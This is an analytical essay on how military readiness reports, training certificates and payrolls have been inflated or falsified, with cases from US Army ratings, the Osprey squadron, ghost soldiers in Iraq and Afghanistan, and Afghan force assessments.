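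Wong's figures suggest that such cuts can close only part of the gap. Halving the training unrelated to combat would have saved at most 21 days, leaving a shortfall of about 20. Most of the combat training requirements came from divisions and lower headquarters, so changing the Army-wide regulation wouldn't necessarily reduce them. However, the figures are more than 20 years old, and the current gap may be quite different.

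It is also unclear whether the cuts have made officers more honest. In its 2025 announcement, the Army promised commanders more flexibility and time for combat training but didn't mention the accuracy of their reports. A fall in false certificates wouldn't necessarily mean officers had become more honest, since nobody needs to fake a certificate for an optional class. A better test would be to sample soldiers recorded as having completed the courses that are still mandatory and find out how many did.

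## Readiness ratings that commanders give their own units

Training records also feed into a unit's readiness rating, a grade for whether its people, equipment and training would let it do its job in a war. Generals use the ratings to decide which units to deploy, and Congress hears about them when it sets the defence budget. The commander who submits the rating is also responsible for much of what it measures.

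An earlier edition of the U.S. Army regulation on readiness reporting described the report as "not a unit report card" and ruled out using it to compare commanders. But Galvin (2023) writes in *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'* that commanders are still expected to get the highest ratings their resources allow.

### How the Army builds a rating

The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) explains how commanders rate their units' readiness. The Army issued a new edition in August 2022, which may have changed some of the thresholds. Under the 2010 rules, a battalion receives four scores, each from 1 (best) to 4.

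| Score | What it compares | Needed for a 1 | Needed for a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel (P) | Soldiers available, out of those required | 90% | 80% |
| Equipment on hand (S) | Items available, out of those required | 90% | 80% |
| Equipment condition (R) | Items in full working order, out of those held | 90% | 70% |
| Training (T) | Points for essential tasks, out of the maximum | 85% | 70% |

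The personnel score also depends on how many soldiers are trained for their particular jobs and how many senior posts are filled. The worst of the three results becomes the score. For training, the commander grades each essential task as trained (3 points), needs practice (2) or untrained (1). If even one task is untrained, the training score can be no better than 3.

The overall rating, called the C-level, is the worst of the four. Since a higher number is worse:

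C = max(P, S, R, T)

A unit rated C-1 has the people, equipment and training to do everything it was designed for, while one rated C-4 needs more people, equipment or training before it can.

The commander can't alter the four scores but can move the overall rating up or down. A battalion commander may change it by one level without permission but must explain why in the report. A two-level change requires a more senior officer's approval, and a three-level change requires approval from Army headquarters.

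### How a battalion can rise a grade without improving

Suppose a battalion requires 700 soldiers and 50 armoured vehicles and has eight essential tasks. Its staff works out the rating, but the commander is unhappy with the result and asks them to go through it again.

| | First count | Score | Second count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers available | 553 of 700 (79%) | P-3 | 567 of 700 (81%) | P-2 |
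| Vehicles on hand | 39 of 50 (78%) | S-3 | 42 of 50 (84%) | S-2 |
| Vehicles working | 27 of 39 (69%) | R-3 | 30 of 42 (71%) | R-2 |
| Training points | 19 of 24 (79%), one task untrained | T-3 | 20 of 24 (83%), none untrained | T-2 |
| Overall | | C-3 | | C-2 |

The 14 extra soldiers are overdue for medical examinations. The staff left them out the first time, but the 2010 rules count them as available unless a doctor has said in writing that they shouldn't deploy. The same rules forbid the commander to deploy them until they have been examined.

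The three extra vehicles are on loan from a neighboring battalion. Loaned equipment counts for the unit that holds it, and because these three work, they improve the R score too. The lender drops from 48 vehicles to 45, which is exactly 90 percent, so it keeps its S-1. The loan raises one battalion's rating without adding any vehicles to the brigade. The vehicles go back after the report, and the lender would need them in a war.

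The training score rises because the commander reconsiders one task and decides that the soldiers only need practice at it. That might be a fair judgment.

The commander could also have skipped the second count and instead raised the C-3 to a C-2 by writing a sentence of explanation. Doing the second count and writing the explanation would make the battalion a C-1. A general who looked only at the overall rating would think it was ready for anything, although the individual scores would still include four 2s.

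There is a good case for letting commanders adjust the rating. A battalion with 79 percent of its soldiers isn't noticeably weaker than one with 80 percent, and a commander may know that the missing soldiers are cooks or that the ones present have just come back from a war. Commanders can also lower a rating that overstates the unit's readiness.

Newer reporting systems automate some of the calculations that units used to do. Trunkey (2013), in a working paper for the Congressional Budget Office, counts this automation among the substantial improvements over the old system. But commanders using the newer system also report whether they can perform each essential task by answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no", and the system has no formula for choosing among these answers.

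Training was the least strictly measured of the four scores. In Army Times' *Objective T*, the Army's director of training says personnel and equipment scores had been rigorously calculated, while units had some "play" in how they reported training. The Army planned to test a stricter method.

It is unclear how often commanders abuse this freedom. The best recent evidence that some do is an internal Army document prepared for General James McConville, who became chief of staff in 2019. According to Task & Purpose's *Soldiers say the Army's relentless push for readiness is 'breaking the force'*, the document attributed inaccurate reports by "some unit leaders" to the drive for the highest ratings. It also found that soldiers thought they and their units were less ready for war, despite the greater emphasis on readiness.

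### The "hollow army" of 1980

On 29 May 1980 General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, told a House subcommittee that "we have a hollow Army". He said units in Europe, Panama and Korea were at full strength, but combat forces in the United States were about 17,000 soldiers short and some of their companies and platoons had been "zeroed out".

The Congressional Research Service's *A Historical Perspective on "Hollow Forces"* reports that by 1979 six of the ten Army divisions in the United States were rated "not combat-ready", as was one of the four in Europe. This fits a journalist's account that Meyer told President Jimmy Carter that year that only four of the ten could deploy. Holmes (1986), in *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 2*, says that only one in ten divisions in the United States was combat-ready in 1980. Holmes was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think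 tank, to argue for a stronger Army, so the Congressional Research Service's figure is probably safer to rely on.

Some of the decline came from a change in the rules. *A "Hollow Army" Reappraised* (Jones, 2012) draws on the script of a talk that Meyer gave to officers at an Army school in January 1979. Meyer said that neither the writers nor the readers of the old ratings had believed them, because they seemed too high. The Army had therefore brought in a new system that measured more things and used a monthly average for the condition of equipment. Most active units dropped one C-level, partly because of the new measurements and partly because the Army had changed what it authorized units to have.

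This was the battalion example in reverse. If the old ratings were inflated, the new ones may well have been more accurate, but a drop caused by new rules isn't evidence that the units had got worse. The Pentagon can still make such changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the law lists what the department must measure but lets it choose the metrics.

Another part of the decline came from an increase in the number of soldiers that units required. Under President Gerald Ford, the Army had grown from 13 active divisions to 16 without permission to recruit more soldiers. If it had spread the soldiers of 13 full divisions over 16, each division would have had 81 percent of the soldiers it required and a personnel score of 2, even though no soldiers had left. In practice, the Army cut support units to help fill the new divisions. It also kept its forces in Europe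 above full strength, which left units at home with more of the shortage.

The Army also had a real shortage of soldiers. It ended fiscal year 1979 with 15,444 fewer than Congress had authorized, and it was losing about 40 percent of new recruits for indiscipline or unsuitability before they finished their first enlistment.

Jones thinks the phrase "hollow army" belonged mainly to a fight over the budget and doesn't fit Meyer's calmer testimony. In February 1980, Meyer had said that the units stationed overseas were in "excellent condition". But that is consistent with his statement in May that the shortage was in the United States. Jones's doubts about the ratings are better supported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 1977 that units interpreted the criteria differently and didn't report the condition of their equipment properly.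 The head count is better evidence of the Army's trouble than the C-levels are.

### The Osprey squadron's maintenance records

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. In 2000 two Ospreys crashed, killing 23 Marines, and the Marine Corps was in danger of losing the programme. Lieutenant Colonel Odin Leberman commanded the Corps's only Osprey training squadron, in North Carolina.

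In January 2001 the secretary of the Navy received an anonymous letter accusing the squadron of falsifying its maintenance records, along with a secret recording. On the tape, Leberman told his Marines that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because "this program is in jeopardy", according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey*. His superiors relieved him of command on 18 January. A Marine general said they had lost confidence in his ability to lead (Garamone, 2001, *Marines Relieve Osprey Commander, Allege Falsification*).

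The Pentagon's inspector general spent six months on the case, conducted 700 interviews and examined more than 219,000 emails. The investigators confirmed that the Osprey squadron had falsified maintenance records and figures on how many aircraft were ready. The falsification lasted from 20 December 2000 to 11 January 2001. It began after the second crash, so it didn't cause either one. The Ospreys were grounded for all of that time, so the false figures couldn't affect flying, but they could affect what people in Washington thought of the aircraft.

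The investigators found no evidence that anyone senior to Leberman had ordered or suggested the falsification. They concluded that he perceived pressure from his superiors and thought he was doing what they wanted. A few other officers knew about the falsification and did nothing.

Eight Marines faced charges and chose hearings before a general instead of a formal trial. The general cleared five of them, including the major general who commanded the aircraft wing, according to AIN's *Officers Found Liable Marine Osprey Inquiry* (2007). The Southeast Missourian's *Osprey investigation finds three liable* reports that the general found Leberman guilty of dereliction of duty, for knowing about the false reports, and of conduct unbecoming an officer, but cleared him of making false official statements. The general also found Leberman's immediate superior, Colonel James Schleining, derelict because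 he should have known about the false reports.

The inspector general's finding leaves the senior officers with much of the responsibility, even if none of them asked for a lie. An officer can lead subordinates to falsify their reports just by making it clear that a programme depends on good numbers.

### Lapsed certificates in Japan

In the summer of 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died on the USS *Fitzgerald* in June and ten on the USS *John S. McCain* in August.

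That September the GAO told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certifications held by the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June. A certification records that a crew has shown it can do a particular kind of work, and some of the expired ones were for seamanship. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. The expired share was over five times what the GAO had found in 2015, when it warned that these ships had no set periods for training between operations.

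Unlike the Osprey squadron, the Navy had accurate records of the problem, so auditors could count the expired certificates. But it kept sending the ships to sea, with written plans for reducing the risk. Each exception may have seemed reasonable when an admiral needed a destroyer that week, but the exceptions added up until a missing certificate no longer stopped a ship from sailing.

An expired certificate doesn't prove that a crew is incompetent, and the 37 percent figure describes a whole group of ships, so it can't show what caused either collision. But the Navy's own investigations found failures of basic seamanship on both ships, the sort of weakness the certificates were supposed to reveal.

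### When a low rating brings money

A gloomy account of the Army could help Meyer get more money for it. He recalled in 1988 that he had "pleaded for more money" when he met Carter in November 1979, and that the Army got it. The Pentagon has since used readiness to argue for money too, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* describes it as a central justification for the Pentagon's budget requests for 2017 and 2018.

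The U.S. Army has long known that commanders might misstate their units' readiness. An earlier edition of its regulation on readiness reporting instructed them to "neither mask nor exaggerate" their units' deficiencies.

Whether a rating is too high or too low probably depends on what its reader is about to decide. A battalion commander whose general is writing evaluations wants a high rating, while a chief of staff asking Congress for money benefits more from a low one. The same commander may want a low rating on arrival, when the predecessor can be blamed for it, and a high one on leaving. Concern about funding can also lead a unit to inflate its rating, as when Leberman's squadron exaggerated its readiness to protect a programme that might be cancelled.

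These biases won't reliably cancel out. If battalions inflate their ratings all year and headquarters stresses the lowest ones at budget time, Congress may hear that the Army is in crisis while a general planning a deployment sees too many units rated C-1. A reader also can't correct for the bias with a standard discount without first knowing whether the ratings are too high or too low.

### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

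Recent audits have found American military equipment in poor condition. The GAO found that none of the 11 types of Army ground vehicle it examined met the Army's goal for the share able to carry out missions in the 2024 fiscal year (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025, *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds*). In June 2026 it reported that only about one in four F-35 fighters was fully mission capable (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*). A unit with that share of its equipment fully mission capable would score R-4 under the Army's 2010 table for ground equipment, although an aircraft that isn't fully mission capable may still be able to fly some missions.

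The Pentagon has been slow to act on such findings. By March 2026, it had carried out 14 of the GAO's 46 recommendations on maintaining and supporting the F-35. In *Military Readiness*, presented to the Senate that month, the GAO reported that military readiness had declined over the past two decades and that more than 150 of its nearly 200 recommendations still needed action (Maurer, 2026).

These figures make the equipment scores easier to check. If most of a fleet is broken and nearly every unit that uses it reports an R-1, either the fleet figures or some of the unit reports are wrong. The figures are much less useful for checking training scores or a commander's decision to raise a C-3 to a C-2. Checking those properly would require a test by outsiders. The equipment scores are therefore probably the most reliable part of the rating today, and the overall rating deserves less trust than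 the four scores behind it.

The public can check less than auditors can. Some of the secrecy is long-standing and is meant to keep enemies from learning which divisions can't fight. The Army's 2010 regulation already had a chapter on classifying readiness data, including figures for the whole Army. But some oversight work is also classified. In December 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General listed a classified evaluation, requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, that has no redacted version. Another report on the list, about how the Pentagon counts graduates of preparatory courses in its recruiting figures, had a public summary.

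In June 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) listed an advisory on the medical packs that Navy corpsmen carry to treat wounded Marines, and on "Medical Material Reporting". The advisory has no redacted version, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors found missing supplies, false reports or neither.

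## Ghost soldiers: payroll fraud in armies from early modern Europe to Iraq and Afghanistan

A ghost soldier is a name on the payroll for someone who does not exist, has left or does not serve, and whose pay someone else takes. A readiness report can also inflate a unit's strength by counting soldiers who shouldn't deploy, but an officer who reports ghosts usually wants money rather than a promotion.

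### How an absent soldier becomes income

The state pays a unit according to the number of soldiers on its roll. A commander who both keeps the roll and handles the pay can therefore pocket a month's wages for every name that doesn't belong to a serving soldier.

Suppose an Afghan battalion has 600 soldiers on its roll and 20 percent of them are ghosts. In November 2019 the American command that funded the Afghan army allowed an average of $487.79 per person for two months' pay, according to *DOD’S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), a report by the American government watchdog SIGAR (Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction). At that rate the 120 ghosts bring in about $29,300 a month, or $351,000 a year. The commander may also be able to sell their food, fuel and boots.

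If 20 percent of this battalion's soldiers exist only on the payroll, the force it can send to attack shrinks by more than 20 percent, because guarding the base, driving, cooking and working the radios still take the same number of soldiers. Suppose those jobs take 200. A planner who believes the battalion has 600 soldiers expects 400 for an attack, but it has 480, which leaves 280, or 30 percent fewer than expected. Against 130 insurgents, the planner expects an advantage of about three to one, but the actual advantage is about two to one. The commander knows this but can't say so without admitting the theft.

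Some ghosts are invented names, and the commander keeps all of their pay. Others are deserters or dead soldiers whose departure nobody has reported, and others are living soldiers who give their officers part of their salary to stay at home. If the 120 ghosts in the example each gave up half their pay, the commander would earn only about $14,600 a month but would run less risk, because the soldiers could come back for an inspection and would have their own reasons to keep quiet.

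### False musters and muster-masters

Many captains in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe ran their companies almost as private businesses. The government sent pay for the number of men counted at a muster, and the captain passed the money on. At the muster, a government official called a muster-master called the roll and inspected the men, horses and weapons. Captains inflated the count by borrowing men from other companies or hiring servants and townsmen to stand in the ranks for a day. The French called these stand-ins *passe-volants*. Under Louis XIV they could be branded or mutilated, and soldiers could earn a reward by denouncing them.

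Muster-masters were also open to bribes, especially when their own pay was late. Honest ones could expect opposition. Thomas Digges, a mathematician who oversaw the musters of the English army in the Netherlands in the 1580s, made enemies among the captains by trying to enforce the rules.

The English crown allowed captains a certain number of "dead pays" in each company, wages for men who didn't exist. The Royal Navy later carried "widows' men" on its ships' books, fictitious sailors whose wages went to a fund for the widows of real ones. These ghosts did little harm to military planning, because the government knew how many there were and could subtract them. Over time, European states took over more of the handling of pay from captains.

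### South Vietnam

South Vietnamese commanders often listed more men than were serving and kept some or all of the extra pay. According to *The War in Numbers*, General Westmoreland estimated that these "ghost" and "ornamental" soldiers might make up 10 percent of the official strength. John Paul Vann, an American adviser, put the share at 20 percent. Nobody could really know the true figure, which surely varied between units and from year to year.

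South Vietnam's official strength at the end of 1967 was 643,000, including its local militias. Westmoreland's estimate would mean that about 64,000 of these men were missing, and Vann's about 129,000. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the force of North Vietnamese regulars that Westmoreland's headquarters counted in the South when the Tet Offensive began. His headquarters was undercounting enemy forces at the time, while also relying on inflated South Vietnamese figures.

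### Iraq: 50,000 names and the garrison of Mosul

In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, from a garrison that was supposed to far outnumber the attackers. On 30 November the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 fictitious names in four military units, according to Al Arabiya's *Probe uncovers 50,000 ‘ghost soldiers’* (2014). The Jordan Times' *Iraq PM says graft probe found 50,000 ‘ghost soldiers’* (2014), a report from the news agency AFP, compares this number to almost four full army divisions.

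Many of the ghosts were probably real people. Uskowi on Iran (2014) quotes a senior officer who told AFP that Iraqis called them "space men". He said each officer could have five guards, and would keep two, send three home and pocket all or part of their salaries. NDTV likewise describes the ghosts as men who paid their officers so they wouldn't have to turn up.

The 50,000 figure was preliminary, because the investigation had begun with a headcount on payday and Abadi's spokesman said a search in the field was still to come. The NZ Herald said it was probably a conservative estimate of the number of soldiers who played no military role. It is unclear which forces the investigation covered. If all 50,000 ghosts belonged to the army, which had perhaps 170,000 to 200,000 soldiers, they made up at least a quarter of it.

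Estimates of the garrison at Mosul differ widely. CounterPunch's *Iraq’s Ghost Army* (2014) says that the government was supposed to have 60,000 soldiers and federal police there but probably had closer to 20,000. Local officials cited by NDTV said there should have been 25,000 soldiers and police but were at best 10,000. The two accounts may cover different forces or areas. They roughly agree on the proportion of the official garrison that was present, which was a third in the first account and at most two-fifths in the second.

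The shortage of troops at Mosul was common in the Iraqi army. The Washington Institute reports that before the city fell, Iraqi brigades often had 2,000 troops instead of 4,000 because of absenteeism. Some of the missing soldiers would have deserted or failed to return from leave, without anyone stealing their pay. A planner who expected 4,000 troops would have overestimated a brigade's strength by just as much whether or not fraud was involved.

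CounterPunch reports that Iraqi officers had often bought their posts and needed to earn the money back. One Iraqi politician said that the officers "are not soldiers, they are investors". A retired general told the NZ Herald that the government might pay for a battalion of 600 that had only 200 soldiers, while officers and the private companies that supplied its food shared the profits.

### The roll call in Afghanistan

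American officers knew about missing Afghan police and soldiers for at least 15 years. In 2006 and 2007, field visits and surveys accounted for only about 76 percent of the more than 45,000 police who should have been on duty, according to Transparency International. In February 2008 about a fifth of the Afghan army's combat troops were absent, according to SIGAR's *Afghan National Army* (2015), an audit that also explains how pay was calculated from attendance.

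A unit commander recorded who was present each day. Battalion staff put the month's attendance into a spreadsheet and sent it to their corps, one of six regional headquarters, where officials worked out the salaries by hand. The finance ministry then sent the money to banks. By 2015 the payroll consisted of 160,000 handwritten pages. The Americans had spent more than $2.3 billion on the army's pay since 2009 but had nobody at the roll calls. Auditors found no evidence that anyone above the unit commander supervised the roll calls either.

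The main safeguard was a roster that each soldier was supposed to sign. In one unit in Herat, a single person seemed to have ticked off everyone on the list. American officials pointed out that soldiers who couldn't write might need to use ticks, but that means the safeguard didn't work for those soldiers.

Pentagon officials had also said that some soldiers might stay on the payroll after they were killed so that their families received money in place of an official death benefit. This is easier to forgive than theft, but unlike the Royal Navy's widows' men, these ghost soldiers were not fixed in number, so planners could not simply subtract them from the troop count.

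The shortfall could be much worse in particular places. Nawa, the farming district whose success in 2009 barely appeared in official reports, was supposed to have 700 police by 2016. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How "ghost soldiers" could frustrate Trump's plans for Afghanistan* (2017) describes how people worried about the problem telephoned local officials, asked how many men were at the nearby checkpoints, and arrived at a total of about 300. Three other sources said 300 to 400. The Star Tribune reported that a new police chief in Helmand, the province that includes Nawa, said that when he asked for help, 40 to 50 percent of the roughly 26,000 personnel assigned to the province, or at least 10,000 people, did not exist.

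### The biometric payroll

In 2016 the Americans ordered a computer system, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which eventually cost $64.8 million. It was supposed to combine attendance, personnel records and pay, and to link each record to a database of soldiers' fingerprints and other biometric data. If a commander invented a soldier, the record would have no matching fingerprints, so the salary would not be paid.

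The pay system and the biometric database never had an electronic link. Someone had to type in each soldier's biometric number, and the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019) found that the pay system could not check whether the number was genuine. The Americans said they compared the two databases by hand every month from August 2020, but SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers among 175,195 records. The records listed two soldiers as born in 1900 and another as having joined the force in 2050.

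The Americans also paid for people who weren't registered in the system, sending $32.4 million in back pay for them in September 2019. The $487.79 in the earlier example comes from another such payment two months later, when they multiplied an average salary by the 180,000 people they expected to be registered. SIGAR counted about $232 million in questionable salary payments in less than two years. That total includes money that may have gone to real soldiers without proper records, so it isn't an estimate of theft.

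A working link would have caught many invented soldiers, but fingerprints on file show only that a person once enrolled, not that he was on duty last month. The database can hold valid fingerprints for deserters, dead soldiers and men who pay to stay at home. Finding them requires in-person headcounts, which the Americans said the COVID-19 pandemic had restricted.

The finance ministry could also alter the list of payments after the Americans had sent the money. Pentagon officials said they had no realistic way to notice as long as the total stayed the same. Between January and September 2020, soldiers who *were* in the system missed almost $55 million in pay.

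Reported strength fell by 42,000, or about 10 percent, when the new system came in, according to Task & Purpose, which describes all 42,000 as nonexistent soldiers. Some were probably real people who weren't enrolled yet. Similarly, ghost soldiers may not explain the whole gap in the spring of 2019, when the system listed fewer than 80,000 soldiers as eligible for pay and the defence ministry's records listed about 181,000. The Pentagon said staffing changes might explain the gap, since a soldier without an assigned position at the end of the pay period wasn't eligible.

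### How many were left in 2021?

Khalid Payenda, Afghanistan's former finance minister, said after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 that most of the 300,000 troops and police on the government's books had not existed. In the BBC's *Afghanistan's ghost soldiers undermined fight against Taliban*, he blames generals who added names to take the wages. *Biden administration still insists Afghanistan had 300,000 security forces before Kabul fell* (Schogol, 2023) collects his estimate and several others. The last column below compares each estimate with the White House's figure of 80,000 Taliban fighters.

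| Source | Afghan forces | What the figure covers | For each Taliban fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 300,000 | Troops and police | 3.8 |
| Jonathan Schroden, an analyst | 179,000 | Troops and police present each day, estimated in January 2021 | 2.2 |
| Atta Mohammad Noor, a northern leader | 50,000 to 100,000 | The military in the final days | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Khalid Payenda | 40,000 to 50,000 | Troops at the end | 0.5 to 0.6 |

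Payenda's job let him see the payroll, but he was also explaining why his own government had fallen. His estimate is for the end of the war, after many units had surrendered or gone home. If he and Schroden were both right, roughly 130,000 people who had been on duty in January were gone by August. That makes it hard to accept that more than 80 percent of the force had been imaginary all along, though the official figure is even less believable.

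Official Afghan police figures from the summer of 2021 were unreliable. On 24 June, the pay system listed 111,850 police, with 96.5 percent present for duty. By late July, the Taliban held about half the country's districts. Yet on 14 August, the day before the government collapsed, the system listed 112,924 police, over 1,000 more than in June, with 93.5 percent present, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

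### Did ghosts cause the collapses?

Ghost soldiers made the garrison at Mosul much weaker than it looked, but they don't explain why the remaining troops broke. *Iraq's phantom army* (Knipp, 2014) puts the number of attackers at about 1,200. The official garrison of 60,000 would have outnumbered them 50 to one, and even 10,000 troops, the lowest estimate, would have outnumbered them about eight to one. The number of attackers is also uncertain, but it would have to be about eight times higher for the two sides to be equal.

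The Iraqi army had other serious problems. The government had purged Sunni officers, Sunni soldiers were deserting in large numbers, and many of the Shiite soldiers came from the south and had few ties to a mainly Sunni city. CounterPunch reports that Iraqi units had not held training exercises in the years before the defeat. The fraud may partly explain this, since a commander who has only 200 of the 600 soldiers on his payroll has a good reason not to assemble them where someone might count them.

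In Afghanistan, the timing suggests that ghost soldiers were not the main cause of the collapse. Roughly a fifth of the combat troops were already missing in 2008, and the government lasted another 13 years. The larger change came after February 2020, when the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. The agreement sharply limited American airstrikes, which had numbered 7,423 in 2019. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft began to leave in May 2021, and units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water. SIGAR concluded that the decision to withdraw destroyed the morale of Afghan soldiers and police.

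President Ashraf Ghani also reorganised the security ministries during the Taliban's offensive. Between March and June 2021, a new interior minister with no police experience replaced or moved 35 of the ministry's 68 most senior officials, according to Sharan's *What Went Wrong* (2022). Sharan argues that appointments based on ethnicity and loyalty to Ghani disrupted the chain of command and contributed significantly to the collapse.

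Ghost soldiers and police made these problems harder to survive. A district with 300 police instead of 700 has fewer people to relieve tired police at a checkpoint or rescue them when they are attacked, and soldiers whose officers steal from them have less reason to fight. The false numbers probably did more to make the collapse a surprise than to cause it, because a government that had 3.8 defenders for every attacker on paper should have lasted for some time.

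### Why the Americans kept paying

American officials had repeated warnings. In 2013, before he became president, Ghani told the head of SIGAR that the United States was paying soldiers and police who didn't exist. In a 2016 letter, SIGAR questioned whether the government was doing enough to avoid paying ghosts.

Part of the reason was practical. The American command said it didn't have enough staff to attend roll calls, and many units were in places too dangerous to visit. But the command could withhold money, and once did so until the army adopted the new pay system. From 2014 it signed yearly agreements that let it penalise the Afghan ministries for failing to meet their obligations. It seldom enforced the agreements well, because its officials thought penalties would make Afghan units less ready to fight.

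That was a reasonable fear. If the Americans had cut a battalion's pay by 20 percent, its commander would have decided who went unpaid, and he could have kept the ghosts' share and shorted real soldiers. Pentagon officials later suggested that the $32.4 million in back pay might have been meant to protect morale, or to prevent bad news coverage, which is much harder to defend.

Some of the people who profited were also too powerful to prosecute. In 2010 investigators arrested Mohammad Zai Salehi, a senior security official, on corruption charges. He telephoned President Hamid Karzai from his jail cell and was free within six hours. That September, President Barack Obama directed American agencies to stop investigating high-level Afghan officials.

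A large Afghan force was also politically convenient for Washington. In July 2021 President Joe Biden used the figure of nearly 300,000 to argue that the Afghan government could survive without American troops. The White House repeated the figure in April 2023, after the US government's own inspector general had published Payenda's estimate.

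## Progress reports from Iraq and Afghanistan

Ghost soldiers made the Afghan army look bigger than it was. American officers also had to report whether its units could fight and whether the war was going well, and for most of two decades they reported progress. Much of the optimism in those reports came from decisions about what to count, when to count it and what to call the result. The public record contains few fabrications that would explain it.

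### Violence that the count left out

In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel led by former secretary of state James Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton, examined how American officials counted violence in Iraq. For one day that July, official reports listed 93 attacks or other significant acts of violence. A careful review of the same day's reports found 1,100, so the official count had left out about 11 of every 12.

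The panel blamed the undercount on the rules for recording attacks. A roadside bomb, rocket or mortar round that hurt no Americans didn't count. The murder of an Iraqi might not count either, and staff left a sectarian attack out of the database if they couldn't tell who was behind it. An officer could apply these rules honestly and still report a figure that was far too low.

Such rules make some sense for a headquarters measuring the danger to its own troops. They were much less useful in 2006, when Iraqis were killing one another in large numbers. If a militia stopped bombing American convoys and began murdering its neighbours, the count would fall even as more people were killed. The figure of 1,100 comes from a single day, though, so it can't show how inaccurate the count usually was.

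### A bad start and a good end

Most American soldiers, diplomats and civilian officials left Afghanistan after a year or less. Sopko (2020), then head of SIGAR, told Congress this was an "annual lobotomy". Short tours also affected what officers reported. According to The Washington Post, Michael Flynn told SIGAR's interviewers that every commander left saying the mission was accomplished, and the next one arrived to find the area in a terrible state.

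Suppose five teams of advisers, one after another, each spend a year with an Afghan battalion that never improves. Each team rates it 4 out of 10 on arrival, when its faults are obvious and the team isn't responsible for them, and 6 out of 10 on leaving. Together, the teams report a gain of ten points. Only a reader who compares the reports will notice that the score drops from 6 to 4 each time a new team takes over.

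SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) reports a similar drop. Officials said new advisers tended to rate Afghan units lower than the previous team had, because the newcomers couldn't see the observations their predecessors had built up. That may be right, since advisers who have spent a year with a battalion will know strengths that a newcomer misses. But they may also have grown attached to it or want to show progress from their year, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

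Some regional commanders began reviewing the assessments to stop ratings from falling without good reason. The headquarters in Kabul checked the reasons for any change, up or down, but didn't have the staff to check unchanged ratings. A new team that thought its predecessors had been too generous therefore had to justify lowering a rating, but could repeat the old one without giving reasons.

### What the first ratings measured

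From 2005, the Americans and their allies graded Afghan army and police units on a four-point scale called the Capability Milestone system. The top grade was CM1, which official statements described as the ability to conduct "independent operations". By March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units had reached that grade.

SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent evaluation of the rating system. The auditors visited 18 units, interviewed the American and allied mentors who assigned the ratings, and reviewed a year of ratings. They concluded that the system had overstated what the units could do.

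The Afghan army's personnel score compared the number of soldiers assigned to a unit with the number authorized, regardless of how many were present. One battalion in the 205th Corps had 795 of its 796 authorized soldiers assigned and received a CM1 for personnel. Only 469 were present for duty, which would have earned it a CM3. Equipment scores had a similar flaw. Bati Kot, a top-rated police district, had ten vehicles but only three capable drivers.

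Counts of recruits and trucks go up almost automatically when a rich country is paying for them. Officials may have chosen these counts because they are easy to collect, though, rather than because they tend to rise. Spending was even easier to raise. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) says that after the Pentagon began describing money as a "weapons system" in 2009, superiors often judged commanders by how much of their aid budget they had spent.

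The mentors often doubted the grades. One in Kunduz wrote that the official form produced a rating that "indicates a much higher level of competence than I am trying to report". Mentors in Orgun, which was graded CM1, wrote that the police there were well trained but that the training needed constant reinforcement. The president and Congress received summaries of the grades, but the staff in Kabul who compiled the summaries didn't have copies of the underlying army assessments.

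Mentors never submitted many of the assessments, including 44 percent of the police reports in December 2009. Staff sometimes carried an old rating forward for as long as four months without saying so. One team in Kabul was so overstretched that it occasionally telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them, but it still submitted ratings.

The worst case was Baghlan-e Jadid, a police district in the north. It received a CM1 rating in August 2008 and kept it until June 2009, when it "graduated" and its mentors left. Nobody assessed it after that, but the March 2010 summary still listed it as CM1. When SIGAR's auditors asked to visit in February 2010, American police mentors told them the district wasn't secure. An official in Kabul said it was "overrun with insurgents" and that its police force barely functioned.

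Some errors could make Afghan forces look weaker than they were. In 2009 the Pentagon gave Congress ratings for as many as 559 police units, far more than mentors were assessing, but it put the unassessed units in the lowest grade. Afghan units also had a reason to look weak, since a unit rated CM1, the top grade, could lose its mentors and the supplies and protection they brought.

Of the 51 army units rated CM1 at some point in the year the auditors studied, 20 fell by at least one grade. This doesn't prove that the original grades were wrong, since units were constantly losing trained soldiers. But units that couldn't stay independent for a year were of little use to a government whose allies were planning to leave.

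### "Independent with advisors"

The command introduced a new rating scale in April 2010 and changed its labels or colours four times by August 2011. Officials told SIGAR that ratings had become artificially inflated and that the people giving them didn't understand the differences between the levels. Both problems justified changing the scale, but the last revision made the top rating easier to reach.

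Young, who worked on SIGAR's studies of the war, writes in *Foreign Assistance Lessons from Afghanistan* that in early 2011 none of the Afghan army's 134 battalions could operate independently. In March, Representative Robert Andrews pointed out to General David Petraeus, the American commander in Afghanistan, that no army or police unit had reached the "independent" rating, and asked what Congress could expect in the next six months.

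In August 2011 the military renamed the top level "independent with advisors". Twelve army battalions had reached it by February 2012. The Pentagon told Congress that the number of police units at that level had risen from 0 in August to 39 in January 2012.

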